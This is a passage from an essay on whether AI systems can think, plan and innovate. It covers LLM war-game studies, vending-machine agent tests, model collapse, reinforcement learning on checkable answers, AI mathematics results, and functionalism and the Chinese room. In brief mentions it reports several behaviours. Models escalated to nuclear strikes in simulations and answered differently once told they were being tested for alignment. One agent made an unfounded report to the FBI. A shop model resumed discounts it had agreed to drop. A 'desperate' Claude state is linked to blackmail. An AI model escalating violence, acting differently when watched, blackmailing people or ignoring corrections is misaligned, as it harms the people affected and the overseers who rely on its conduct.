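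The models showed some strategic skill. At low levels of conflict, Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time, which made it look reliable. At higher levels, it usually went further than it had announced. It won all six of its open-ended games against the other two models.

Its opponents had a record of this behaviour but failed to adjust to it. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models, even though it correctly noted that they were exploiting its restraint. It once wrote that its awareness was "not yet translating into strong corrective mechanisms". This resembles the patients with brain damage who worked out which decks of cards were bad and still chose from them. In games with a deadline, however, GPT-5.2 became far more aggressive and won six out of eight. In one of these, Gemini warned that GPT-5.2's empty threats might hide a real strike, but then predicted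 another empty threat.

So the models could change strategy, but often didn't when the evidence warranted it. The numbers are small, and the scenarios with different deadlines also had different stories, so something other than the deadline may have changed GPT-5.2's behaviour.

The study attracted attention mainly because at least one side used nuclear weapons in 95% of games. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident escalated an already extreme choice. No model chose any of the eight options for concession or surrender. Payne suggests that the models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. Another explanation he considers is that human restraint is weaker than it looks and has never faced enough pressure.

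The rules of the game may also explain the escalation. The side that takes the more extreme action generally gains territory, and a side that gains enough territory wins. One of the two leaders was also described as unpredictable and fond of dramatic gestures. No people played under the same conditions, so we can't tell how much of the escalation was peculiar to the models. An earlier study by Max Lamparth and colleagues did compare models with national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and Payne reports that the models were significantly more aggressive.

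Small changes in wording can also alter what models do in such exercises. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war, from 0 to 100, in 32 scenarios. The average rating was 20.7. It fell to 7.3 when he added a sentence telling the models that this was a test of their alignment with human values, and ratings dropped for all 20 models. The models' apparent priorities also changed. Without the sentence, the chance of success had the largest influence on 17 models; with it, civilian casualties had the largest influence on 12. This was mostly because the models gave less weight to success and public support, rather than more weight to civilian casualties. If one sentence can change the results this much, a simulation is weak evidence of what the same model would do in a real headquarters.

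War games also supply options that real commanders have to think of for themselves, with tired subordinates, unreliable reports and lives at stake. Payne gave his models a list of actions, and *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) gave models the same briefings and options as human players in exercises designed for training. These studies test whether a model can choose well from a list, so they can't confirm that AI is able to command, or Hunter and Bowen's claim that it never will be.

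### Running a shop

Vending-Bench, a 2025 test by Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs, gives a model the open-ended task of running a simulated vending machine business for months. The model starts with $500, pays a daily fee of $2, finds suppliers by email, orders stock and sets prices. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model at the time, finished with about $2,200 on average, while the one person who tried the test finished with $844. But the worst of the model's five runs ended below $500. Some runs collapsed after a small mistake, such as assuming that a delivery had already arrived. In one, the model decided to close the business, found that it was still paying the daily fee, and tried to report the charge to the FBI as a crime.

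Anthropic and Andon Labs also had a model run a real shop in Anthropic's office in 2025. It gave discounts to the company's employees, who made up nearly all of its customers. When an employee pointed out that this made no sense, the model agreed and announced that it would stop, but within days it was offering discounts again.

Newer models do better. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into about $8,000 on average in a harder version that runs for a simulated year. But Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could make around $63,000.

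Long tasks are hard partly because errors add up. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and one uncorrected mistake ruins the job, its chance of getting through 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. At 99.9% per step, the chance is about 90%, so a modest gain in reliability looks like a sudden new ability. Real agents can notice and repair their mistakes, but a false belief that stays in the context can spoil everything that follows. People avoid some of this trouble because they keep seeing evidence of their mistakes, as when a shopkeeper who thinks a delivery has arrived finds the shelf empty.

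### How much experience counts as little?

Whether people need less data than AI systems depends on whether we count what people learned beforehand. In 2018 Rachit Dubey and colleagues asked people to play a simple video game with ladders, keys and enemies, which took them about two minutes. The researchers then redrew the game so that players' ordinary knowledge of objects no longer helped them, but kept its underlying structure the same. People now took more than 20 minutes, so most of their speed in the original game had come from what they already knew.

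Some of this knowledge comes from a lifetime of experience and some from evolution. Fletcher and Benveniste's history of action neurons covers hundreds of millions of years of trial and error, so leaving evolution out of the comparison is a large omission. But people can't have inherited the details. The human genome has about three billion letters, and at two bits per letter it holds at most 750 megabytes, less than many phone apps. That is enough to build a brain that readily learns about solid objects and other people's intentions, but too little to store detailed records of past emergencies.

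Machines get nearly all their experience from training. A professional who played ten games of Go a day for 40 years would play 146,000, while AlphaGo Zero played more than 30 times as many in three days. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on over 15 trillion tokens of text. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the age of about 12, so the models were trained on something like 150,000 times as much language. But children also see, touch and move things. Yann LeCun has estimated that a four-year-old has seen some 50 times as many bytes of data as a large language model gets from text, though much of what we see is repetitive.

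A fair comparison should therefore separate becoming competent from adapting to an unfamiliar task. People need far less experience than current systems to become competent, which is a real advantage, though nobody knows whether it reflects a difference in kind. Once both are competent, they need much more similar amounts of new information for an unfamiliar task. In 2023 DeepMind trained an agent on a huge range of simulated tasks, and it then adapted to new ones about as quickly as people did, without any change to its weights. Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 also suggest this similarity. When Fletcher calls human intelligence "low-data", he counts only the new information for people but all of the training for computers.

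People and language models still differ in what they retain from a new situation. A guide who has lost a path to a landslide will look at steep slopes differently for the rest of her life, whereas a language model with fixed weights keeps only the notes its system has saved. The gap between 62.7% and 99.9% suggests that good record-keeping can make up for much of this difference over the length of a game, which is much shorter than a guide's career.

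## Can AI systems recognise and build on their own discoveries?

Fletcher and Benveniste argue that language models cannot learn from their own successes. A guide who finds a way round a landslide knows that her plan has worked when the party reaches the pass, and she can use the route again. Chess programs can also learn from success, because they detect when they have won. But Fletcher and Benveniste say that a language model gets worse when developers train it on its own output, because a computer can't identify which new works are good. In their view, the model therefore cannot pick out any discoveries it happens to make, and improves only by copying human writers. They call such models "plagiarists, not creatives" and conclude that computers will never innovate.

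Unlike the argument about logic gates, this one starts from an experimental result. The result is real, but Fletcher and Benveniste misidentify its cause.

### Why models get worse on their own output

Researchers call the decline model collapse. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each new model on text written by the previous one instead. By the ninth generation, a passage about medieval architecture had turned into a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. *Anchored or Drifting* (2026) summarises the finding as the loss of the unusual cases at the edges of the distribution, known as its tails.

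A small example shows why rare cases disappear. Suppose we have 100 detective stories, and in two of them the narrator turns out to be the murderer. A model learns this proportion exactly and writes 100 new stories, each with a 2% chance of using the same trick. The chance that none of them uses it is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. If none does, a model trained only on the new stories will have no examples of the trick and won't use it. If one story uses it, the chance of losing it in the next generation is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Overall, the chance that the trick has disappeared is just over half after five generations and about 70% after ten. In the long run it is 98%, and in the remaining 2% of cases every story ends up using the trick.

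Real models lose rare cases faster than this. *ForTIFAI* (2025) points out that programs generating text often favour the most likely continuations, so even a perfect model would produce too many common cases. A program that always chose the most common type of narrator would eliminate the murderous narrator in a single generation.

Keeping the original data largely solves the problem. If we train each new model on the original 100 stories and 100 new ones, at least 1% of the training stories will always have a murderous narrator. According to *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026), collapse is provably inevitable when synthetic data replace all the training data in each generation. But *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) cites several studies in which accumulating old and new data prevented complete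 collapse. Even in Shumailov's experiment, the damage was minor when each generation's training data included 10% of the original text.

Models collapse when they copy their own output without selecting the best of it. This problem has little to do with computers and isn't peculiar to language. People who learned stories only from one another's retellings would also lose the rare ones, and a chess program trained to imitate all its own moves, regardless of who won, would not improve. Fletcher and Benveniste are right that a system needs some way to detect success, but wrong to assume that only games provide one.

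### Learning from checkable answers

The Chinese company DeepSeek showed in January 2025 how much a language model can gain from its own writing. It gave a model problems in mathematics and programming, and had it write several attempts at each one. A program then compared the final answer with the known answer, or ran the code on test cases. If a correct attempt gets a reward *r* of 1 and an incorrect one gets 0, the training signal for each attempt is

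(*r* − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose two of eight attempts are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets +1.73 and each incorrect one gets −0.58. Training makes the model more likely to write the steps in the correct attempts and less likely to write those in the incorrect ones. If all eight attempts are wrong, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from that problem.

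This version, called R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 71.0% on an American mathematics competition without being given worked solutions to imitate at this stage. To make the finished model, DeepSeek-R1, the company trained on about 600,000 pieces of reasoning that an intermediate version had written, all with correct answers. So a language model can improve by training on its own writing, provided that something has removed the mistakes.

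Researchers dispute how much such training adds. In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues compared models before and after this kind of reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models solved at least as many problems when both were given many attempts. Training had mostly made the models more reliable at finding solutions they could already reach occasionally. Even so, learning to favour those solutions is the sifting that Fletcher and Benveniste say a language model cannot do.

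Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve builds on its discoveries without retraining the model. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes how AlphaEvolve uses Google's Gemini model to write and "evolve" programs, sometimes hundreds of lines long. For example, mathematicians have used AI to look for large sets of points on a grid in which no three form an isosceles triangle. A checking program can test every set of three points and use the total number of points as the score. The system keeps high-scoring programs, and the language model modifies them to produce the next batch. In 2025 AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 tables of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a well-known method from 1969 requires.

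A proof is harder to score than a number, but mathematicians can write proofs in a programming language called Lean. A small program then checks that every step follows from the axioms or from earlier steps. An AI system can therefore test whether it has succeeded even when nobody knows the answer in advance.

Skills learned from checkable problems may also carry over to problems that no program can check. In July 2025, an OpenAI model solved five of the six problems in the International Mathematical Olympiad, writing its proofs in ordinary language for former medallists to grade. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025), the company credited general-purpose reinforcement learning and said the model had received very little training specific to the competition. OpenAI didn't publish the technical details, so we can't tell how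 it scored the practice proofs.

### The record in 2026

Claims about AI discoveries need careful checking. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the model had found existing solutions that the person who runs a website about the problems had missed. This was useful, but it fits Fletcher and Benveniste's description of models as copiers.

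The next year's results are harder to explain that way. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved Erdős's 1946 unit-distance conjecture. Erdős thought that as points are added to a plane, the maximum number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than the number of points. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that the disproof has already led to further work.

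On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by another unreleased model. The company gave the model about 4,000 problems and published 372 groups of results, according to The Indian Express (*OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*). Nearly all of them came from a single agent answering a single prompt. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) lists a claim that five colours are not enough to colour the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a colour.

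The manuscripts vary in reliability. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI revised 14 more, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

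A Lean proof can still leave doubt, because somebody has to check that the code matches the original problem and the written argument. In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and colleagues later found that the Lean code doesn't correspond to the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

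On 26 October, OpenAI claimed three more major results. It published the proofs of two, including a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a proposed limit on how fast any algorithm can solve certain logic problems. Two of the computer scientists who proposed the hypothesis are helping to examine that proof, but SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999* notes that they don't want anyone to treat their participation as certification. OpenAI is withholding the third proof, which covers the mathematical foundations of particle physics in 1,147 pages, while a committee of physicists examines it. Until outsiders can read that proof, it is weak evidence of what AI can do.

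Success rates also matter, because a long list of solved problems is less impressive if the model failed at many more. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 open Erdős problems Epoch AI tested it on, within a fixed budget. OpenAI's 372 groups of results from about 4,000 problems suggest a success rate of around 9%, if each group answers one problem. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the models, problems and amounts of computing were different. Human mathematicians also fail at most open problems, and nobody has tested a group of them on the same 68 with a similar budget. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, which would make its success rate easier to interpret.

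It can be hard to tell who made a discovery. Anthropic announced in September 2026 that Claude had helped to discover a new enzyme system. The New York Times then reported that a research group in Copenhagen had studied the system for four years and says it had shared its findings with Claude. In a similar dispute, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on the Navier–Stokes problem, allege that OpenAI used their ideas, which the company denies. If either complaint is right, people recognised what was promising before the AI system did.

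### Who picks out the discoveries?

Fletcher and Benveniste concede that AI has "brute-forced" solutions to problems that scientists and engineers had defined. They could put most of the mathematical results in this category, since people chose many of the problems and wrote the checking software. But the term is misleading, because the number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length and no system can try them all. A system has to recognise promising steps long before the checker can accept a finished proof.

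The models may also have chosen some of the questions themselves. Infobae reports that several mathematicians doubt anyone at OpenAI thought of some of these questions, since they were very specific or went against what experts believed. OpenAI did not answer a question about this. If the mathematicians are right, the concession does not cover those results, because no scientist defined the problems.

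Without a formal check, however, models are bad at judging their own work. In a challenge called First Proof, leading mathematicians set ten research problems whose solutions they had found but not published. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, estimated that the models together solved about eight in the first round, but also produced thousands of pages of "garbage". They made hard-to-spot mistakes in long calculations, or cited published theorems as though they proved more than they did. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that correctness is hard to establish on such problems without expert review.

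Kirgis and colleagues found a similar weakness in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on questions from two unpublished papers intended for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome. Two projects are a small sample, and the original authors may have judged the results against their own solutions. But in open-ended research, much of the work is deciding whether a finding is worth reporting, and no automatic checker could do that for the agents.

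### Where there is no test

Fletcher and Benveniste write that in fields such as politics, business and teaching, people interact unpredictably and no clear causal model exists. A program can't run a tax reform a million times to see which version works. Developers can instead train a second model to predict which outputs people will like, and use its predictions as the reward. DeepSeek avoided this when it trained R1-Zero, because a model under heavy training learns to exploit the second model's mistakes.

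But people don't have a reliable test in these fields either. A minister may have to wait ten years to see what her reform did, and by then a recession may have hidden its effects. Publishers reject novels that later become classics. Fletcher and Benveniste write that no experiment can verify a hypothesis about causes, and they advise students to try out their inventions and measure the effects. An AI system could do the same if people let it act and told it the results. Progress would be slow because each trial takes so long, but slow feedback limits people too, so it isn't a difference in kind.

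People have one advantage here, which is that they can test their work on themselves first. If a comic writer laughs at her own joke, that is some evidence that it will work on others. A language model has to predict people's reactions from what it has learned about them. How well a model can do this is an empirical question, but the sameness of much machine fiction suggests that current models don't do it very well.

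### Exploring a space and transforming it

The philosopher Margaret Boden, whose work Fletcher and Benveniste cite, distinguished several kinds of creativity. Two of them involve a conceptual space, her term for a structured way of thinking, such as Euclidean geometry or the rules of tonal music. People can explore a space and find things in it that nobody had noticed, or transform it by changing one of its defining rules, which makes previously impossible ideas possible. Mathematicians transformed one when they dropped Euclid's assumption about parallel lines and developed new geometries.

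Boden counted exploration as real creativity, and it is the kind AI systems have most clearly shown so far. AlphaEvolve searched a space of programs for better ones, and OpenAI's models found proofs in a space defined by axioms. Even the disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, if correct, is exploration, because it leaves the definitions of a problem and an algorithm unchanged, though it would overturn an assumption behind hundreds of papers. Fletcher and Benveniste's claim that computers cannot detect and build on their own successes is therefore false wherever a program can check the result.

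Their claim about transformation is still largely untested. They say that problems in politics and business need "transformations of existing causal models", not just adjustments to them. Lean allows transformation in mathematics, since it accepts new definitions as readily as old ones, but it doesn't measure whether a new definition is worth having. Mathematicians usually decide that by using the concept in their own work, which they can't do if they can't follow the paper. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee describes a senior colleague who found a manuscript on one of his favourite problems unintelligible. One of these papers could contain a new idea that no one, including the model, has recognised as important.

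Boden thought computers were capable of transformation, since a program can alter its own rules, and she expected AI to have less trouble generating new ideas than evaluating them. This supports Fletcher and Benveniste's view that evaluation is the bottleneck, but not their view that the bottleneck is permanent. Some transformations pass a test that existed before them. Astronomers had long known that Mercury's orbit shifts by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts. In 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity, which replaced Newton's concepts of space, time and gravity, gives the right figure.

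Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested training a model only on what people knew before general relativity and seeing whether it arrives at the theory. If it did, the result would be hard to dismiss as exploration. A failure would be less informative, because there may be too little text from before 1915 to train a model as capable as current ones.

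## If a machine performs every function of a mind, is it a mind of the same kind?

Suppose a machine passed Hassabis's test and every other test of what a mind can do. Functionalists, who define mental states by what they do, would probably call it a mind like ours. Others would say it still lacked understanding or feeling, and a few deny that any machine could pass all these tests.

### Defining a state by its role

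In *The Nature of Mental States* (1967), Putnam argued that pain is probably not a physical or chemical state of the brain. If it were, mammals, reptiles and octopuses would all have to be in that same state whenever they were in pain, and no creature incapable of pain could ever be in it. Putnam thought this was unlikely but possible, since octopuses and mammals evolved nearly identical eye structures from different cells. The brain-state theory also covers every other mental state, so it would be false if even one, such as hunger, had a different physical basis in octopuses and mammals.

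Putnam proposed instead that pain is a functional state of the whole organism. We can describe an organism with a table that gives, for every combination of internal state and sensory input, the probability of each next state and each movement. The table doesn't specify what the states are made of, so a brain and a computer could both fit it. Putnam thought an organism capable of pain must also have something like preferences, learn from experience, have sensors that normally signal damage, and strongly prefer to avoid those signals.

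Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, reached a related view by considering what mental words mean. He imagines a detective who says that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr. Body. The detective describes what each did, such as Y setting a time bomb in the attic and X firing three shots through the French windows. The listeners don't know who X, Y and Z are, but the story gives each a role. If the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, and of no other three people, then X must be Plum, Y Peacock and Z Mustard.

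Lewis thinks words like "pain" work in the same way. The story in this case is everyday psychology, meaning all the things everybody knows about what causes mental states and what they lead to. Applied to fear, his argument has two premises:

- Fear is whatever state occupies the fear role (from the meaning of the word).
- In people, neural state N occupies the fear role (from physiology).

It follows that fear in people is neural state N. A different state could occupy the role in an octopus or a machine.

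Putnam would therefore say that a frightened machine is in the same state as a frightened person, while Lewis would say that the two are in different states that do the same job, just as different people can hold the same office.

### Could a machine be afraid?

Roughly, a state plays the fear role if signs of danger cause it and it turns attention and action towards safety until the danger seems to have passed. Its effects also depend on other mental states. If two guides are equally afraid of a landslide, one who thinks only of herself may run, while one who believes her party depends on her may stay and look for another route.

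That last point separates functionalism from behaviourism, which defines mental states by behaviour alone. The standard objection to behaviourism is that we can't say what a desire makes people do without mentioning their beliefs. Block gives an example in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Someone who wants an ice cream cone will take one she is offered, but not if she thinks it contains axle grease.

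Nothing in the fear role requires neurons or adrenaline, so a machine could in principle have a state that fills it. Functionalists can still say that no present machine is afraid. The "desperate" state that makes Claude more likely to resort to blackmail fills part of this role, but it doesn't seem to last the way a mood does, and people disagree about whether Claude has desires.

Lewis allowed for imperfect matches. If the detective says Y went to the attic at 11:17 when it was 11:37, we still know whom he means, but if his story is nowhere near true of anyone, the names refer to nobody. Similarly, a state would count as fear if it did nearly everything fear does but not if it did only a little of it, with no sharp line between the two cases.

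Critics often object that functionalism leaves out how fear feels. In *Mad Pain and Martian Pain* (1980), Lewis replied that pain is a feeling, so a theory of what makes a state pain is already a theory of how it feels. His reply is consistent, but it won't persuade anyone who doubts that a state's functional role makes it what it is.

### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, offers those doubters an argument. "Qualia" is the philosophers' word for the way experiences feel.

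1. Suppose that a silicon machine could have exactly the same functional organisation as Chalmers's brain and yet have no experience.
2. Surgeons could then turn Chalmers into this machine gradually. They replace one neuron with a chip that gives the same outputs for the same inputs, then replace its neighbour, and continue until no neurons are left. He behaves normally at every stage.
3. He has rich experience at the start and none at the end, so his experience must either disappear suddenly or fade.
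4. A sudden disappearance is implausible. Replacing one neuron, or even a few molecules in it, would switch off a whole field of experience, and no known law of nature has such abrupt breaks.
5. If his experience fades, then halfway through he becomes someone whom Chalmers calls Joe. At a basketball game, Joe says that the uniforms are bright red and yellow and that his head is throbbing, but he sees only a tepid pink and feels a mild twinge. He reasons as well as ever, yet he is wrong about everything he is experiencing.
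6. It is implausible that a rational, conscious person could be so wrong about his own experience. So his experience doesn't fade, and the machine in step 1 must be conscious after all.

Critics usually reject step 6. Some people with brain damage deny that they are blind, so people can be massively mistaken about their own experience. Chalmers answers that these people's reasoning is impaired, unlike Joe's. I think a different objection is stronger. The chips make Joe say whatever his neurons would have made him say, so he would give the same reports whether or not his experience had faded. We have reason to trust such reports from people with ordinary brains, but anyone who doubts that chips can support experience has no reason to trust them from someone whose brain is half chips. Mogensen's *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* offers another way to reject the argument, for people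 who think that consciousness has vague boundaries and depends on the structure of brain activity as a whole.

The philosopher John Searle suggested that the patient might realise what was happening but be unable to say so. The patient would want to shout that he was going blind, but would hear his own voice calmly reporting a red object. Chalmers replies that such thoughts would have nowhere to occur, because the remaining neurons are doing exactly what they did before and Searle wouldn't say the chips were having the thoughts.

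Chalmers considers another version of the argument stronger. In it, surgeons install a silicon copy of one of his brain circuits, with a switch that puts either the original or the copy in control. If the two produced different experiences, flipping the switch could make an apple look red, then blue, then red again, and he would never notice. This version also depends on the premise that a rational person notices large changes in his own experience.

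Even if the argument succeeds, it covers only machines that share the brain's organisation in enough detail to determine everything the person could do. Chalmers thinks copying the brain neuron by neuron would probably be enough. Language models don't copy it at that level, so the argument gives no reason to think they feel anything. The argument also doesn't show that anybody could make the chips. Mogensen points out that Chalmers's principle is compatible with a world in which only neurons and similar cells can have the required organisation.

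### The Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) argued that running the right program is not enough for understanding. His main example was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, gets one burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying. The program could infer, as readers do, that he didn't eat it.

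Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines that he is locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and rules in English. The rules tell him which Chinese symbols to hand back in response to others, based only on their shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside call one batch a story, another batch questions, and the symbols he hands back answers. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand the story. Since he does everything a computer does when it runs the program, Searle concludes that the computer wouldn't understand the story either.

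A popular reply is that Searle is only one part of a system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. He answers that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, so that the whole system was inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word. But something can be true of a system without being true of the host it runs inside. When one computer simulates another, for example, the simulated computer can crash while the real one keeps working. So Searle has shown that he wouldn't understand Chinese, but he hasn't ruled out that the system would.

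The picture of a man with a rule book is also misleading. The small language model Llama-3.1-8B needs roughly 16 billion arithmetic operations to produce one token. At one operation per second, Searle would need about 500 years for each token. Speed does not affect the logic of his argument. But the argument relies on our finding it obvious that the room contains no understanding, and we have no experience with anything like this room.

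Other critics proposed putting the program in a robot with a camera and limbs, or having it simulate every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle says he could run the robot from inside the room without knowing some of his symbols came from a camera. He adds that he could simulate the neurons by turning valves in a network of water pipes, and neither he nor the pipes would understand Chinese. Chalmers disagrees about the pipes because he thinks any system with the brain's organisation would have the same experiences.

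Searle accepts that machines can think, since he considers brains to be machines. He says other materials might also produce understanding, but only if they have the same causal powers as a brain, a position he later called biological naturalism. He sets no limit on what a computer can do, because he assumes the room's answers are perfect. If he is right, a computer could plan the guide's route over the ridge without knowing what a mountain is.

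### A nation and a lookup table

In *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), Block asked whether the population of China could have a mind. He imagined each person doing the work of a neuron, and all of them together controlling an artificial body by radio. If the nation were organised like a brain, functionalists would have to say that it could feel pain, separate from any pain its citizens felt. Block found this hard to believe. Chalmers replied that it is just as hard to believe that 100 billion neurons could feel anything, and yet they do.

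Putnam said that nothing capable of pain has parts that are separately capable of it, which would exclude the nation. He wanted to avoid counting a swarm of bees as a single creature in pain. Block showed that this rule is arbitrary. He imagined a region of space where tiny creatures fly ships that behave exactly like the elementary particles in our bodies. If you lived there and ate the local food, your body would eventually consist of these ships, but you would presumably still feel pain.

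Block's best-known machine raises a challenge about intelligence rather than experience. Programmers write down every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour. During a test, the machine looks up a stored conversation that begins like the current one and types the next line. It can reply sensibly to anything a judge says without working anything out for itself.

Nobody could build this machine. If the judge chose from only 1,000 possible remarks at each of 30 turns, the machine would need to store 1,000³⁰, or 10⁹⁰, conversations, while the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block's argument doesn't depend on building it, though. He wanted to show that behaviour alone can't make a system intelligent, because how the system produces that behaviour also matters. The philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami objects in *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005) that the fault lies in the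 machine's behaviour, because it only says what its programmers told it to say, like a suitor reciting poetry that somebody whispers to him.

Functionalists can agree with Block about this machine, since nothing inside it plays the roles of belief and desire. Block also doesn't claim that only human thought processes count as intelligent. He says that if we traded with Martians and enjoyed their films, then discovered that their minds worked very differently from ours, it would be crude chauvinism to decide that they weren't intelligent.

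Language models are not lookup tables of this sort. Llama-3.1-8B is about 16 gigabytes, while the 15 trillion tokens of its training text would take up about 60,000 gigabytes, so it can't have stored all that text, let alone every possible conversation. This doesn't settle whether its internal processes are good enough to count as intelligent. The evidence that models plan rhymes ahead and represent characters' beliefs bears on that question more directly than the quality of their answers does.

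### Skill and the body

Objections about capability are easier to test, because they predict that machines will fail at something. Hubert Dreyfus, another Berkeley philosopher, argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that intelligence depends on bodily skill and a practical sense of what matters, which nobody can reduce to rules. He and his brother Stuart later argued that beginners follow rules but experts respond directly to the whole situation. They had the chess master Julio Kaplan play a slightly weaker master at five seconds a move while adding up numbers he heard about once a second. Kaplan still more than held his own, which suggests he wasn't choosing his moves by deliberate calculation.

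Dreyfus was largely right about programs with handwritten rules. Learned systems avoid much of his objection, because training can give them skills, such as evaluating a Go position, that nobody has to put into words. By 1992 Dreyfus was also considering neural networks, and he thought they could generalise as people do only if they had humanlike needs and bodies. Language models are evidence against this, since they often pick out what matters in an everyday situation without a body, though they learned to do so from people who have one.

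Dreyfus's case is stronger for physical skill, but a machine's body doesn't have to resemble ours. In 2023, a drone-racing system called Swift won 15 of 25 races against three human champions after learning to fly mostly in simulation.

### Does consciousness depend on life?

Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, thinks the body matters mainly for experience. In an interview with Tubali in *How AI is quietly changing what we think the human mind is*, he says that computers can separate software from hardware but brains have no such division, because neurons also fire for metabolic and chemical reasons. He also says that human thought happens in continuous physical time, while an algorithm specifies only the order of its steps. A program can loop forever, but a person eventually gets hungry and does something else.

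Seth suggests that every conscious experience may rest on a basic feeling of being alive. If so, consciousness depends on life and not on information processing. He says he has "no idea" whether this is true.

The loop example doesn't show a lasting limit on machines, since engineers can add a timer that interrupts a stuck program, and Seth accepts that AI could operate in continuous time. He doesn't claim that a machine must be conscious to be capable. As The Transmitter summarises his view, intelligence is about doing and consciousness is about experiencing. He thinks a language model trained through a body in the physical world might truly understand without being conscious.

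A functionalist can reply that staying alive is also something a system does, and that a machine like the robots Man and Damasio proposed might do it with other materials. Seth could answer that such a machine would be alive. Both would then agree that it might be conscious, and that ordinary computers are not conscious if consciousness requires the processes that keep a system alive.

### Does engineering a mind require a model of it?

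Jobst Landgrebe, the founder of a German AI company, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, argue that no machine will ever match human intelligence. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, they describe the mind as a complex system whose elements and interactions keep changing, so no set of equations models it adequately. Smith summarizes the argument in an interview with Dormehl (2022), *Why AI will never rule the world*, saying that every AI system is mathematical and nobody can model intelligence mathematically, so no machine can emulate it.

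Landgrebe accepts that if we had equations for every molecule in the brain, we could probably replicate it on a computer. He thinks we will never have them, and points out that we don't fully understand how even the simplest bacterium works. So unlike Searle and Seth, he and Smith claim that computers will be unable to do certain things.

Their argument assumes that engineers have to model intelligence before they can produce it, but training makes this unnecessary. AlphaGo's developers had no equations for how experts judge a position. A machine could also hold a sensible conversation without being able to predict what a particular person would have said, just as a weather program can simulate a year of realistic weather even though it can't predict whether it will rain in London a year from today. Two months before ChatGPT came out, Landgrebe told Dormehl that he used to turn down customers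 who wanted chatbots because "they won't work".

### Where Fletcher stands

Fletcher doesn't fully belong to either camp. Like Searle, he regards the brain as a machine and thinks its physical mechanism is what matters. But Searle assumes the computer performs perfectly and denies only that it understands. Fletcher says the computer will be unable to think in stories, and he doesn't attribute this to a lack of consciousness.

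Fletcher's view is compatible with functionalism. A functionalist can accept that only some hardware can fill a given role, and Fletcher allows that a future machine other than a computer might think in stories. If Chalmers had his operation with chips built from logic gates, Fletcher would have to predict that Chalmers would gradually lose the ability to plan. This is a claim about capability, and the fact that neurons signal in one direction is not a good reason to believe it.

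Fletcher and Benveniste are closer to Block's position when they judge a machine's stories by how it produces them. Their argument would be good if language models stored plots the way Block's machine stores conversations, but the models don't.

### How detailed should the description be?

Putnam recognised that a single system fits many functional descriptions at once. We therefore can't say whether a machine performs every function of a mind until we decide how detailed the description should be. Here are four descriptions of fear:

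| Description | What fits it |
|---|---|
| Signs of danger cause it, and it leads to avoidance | People, octopuses, and a robot vacuum cleaner that backs away from stairs |
| The everyday role, including links to attention, beliefs and desires | People and probably many other animals; language models at most in part |
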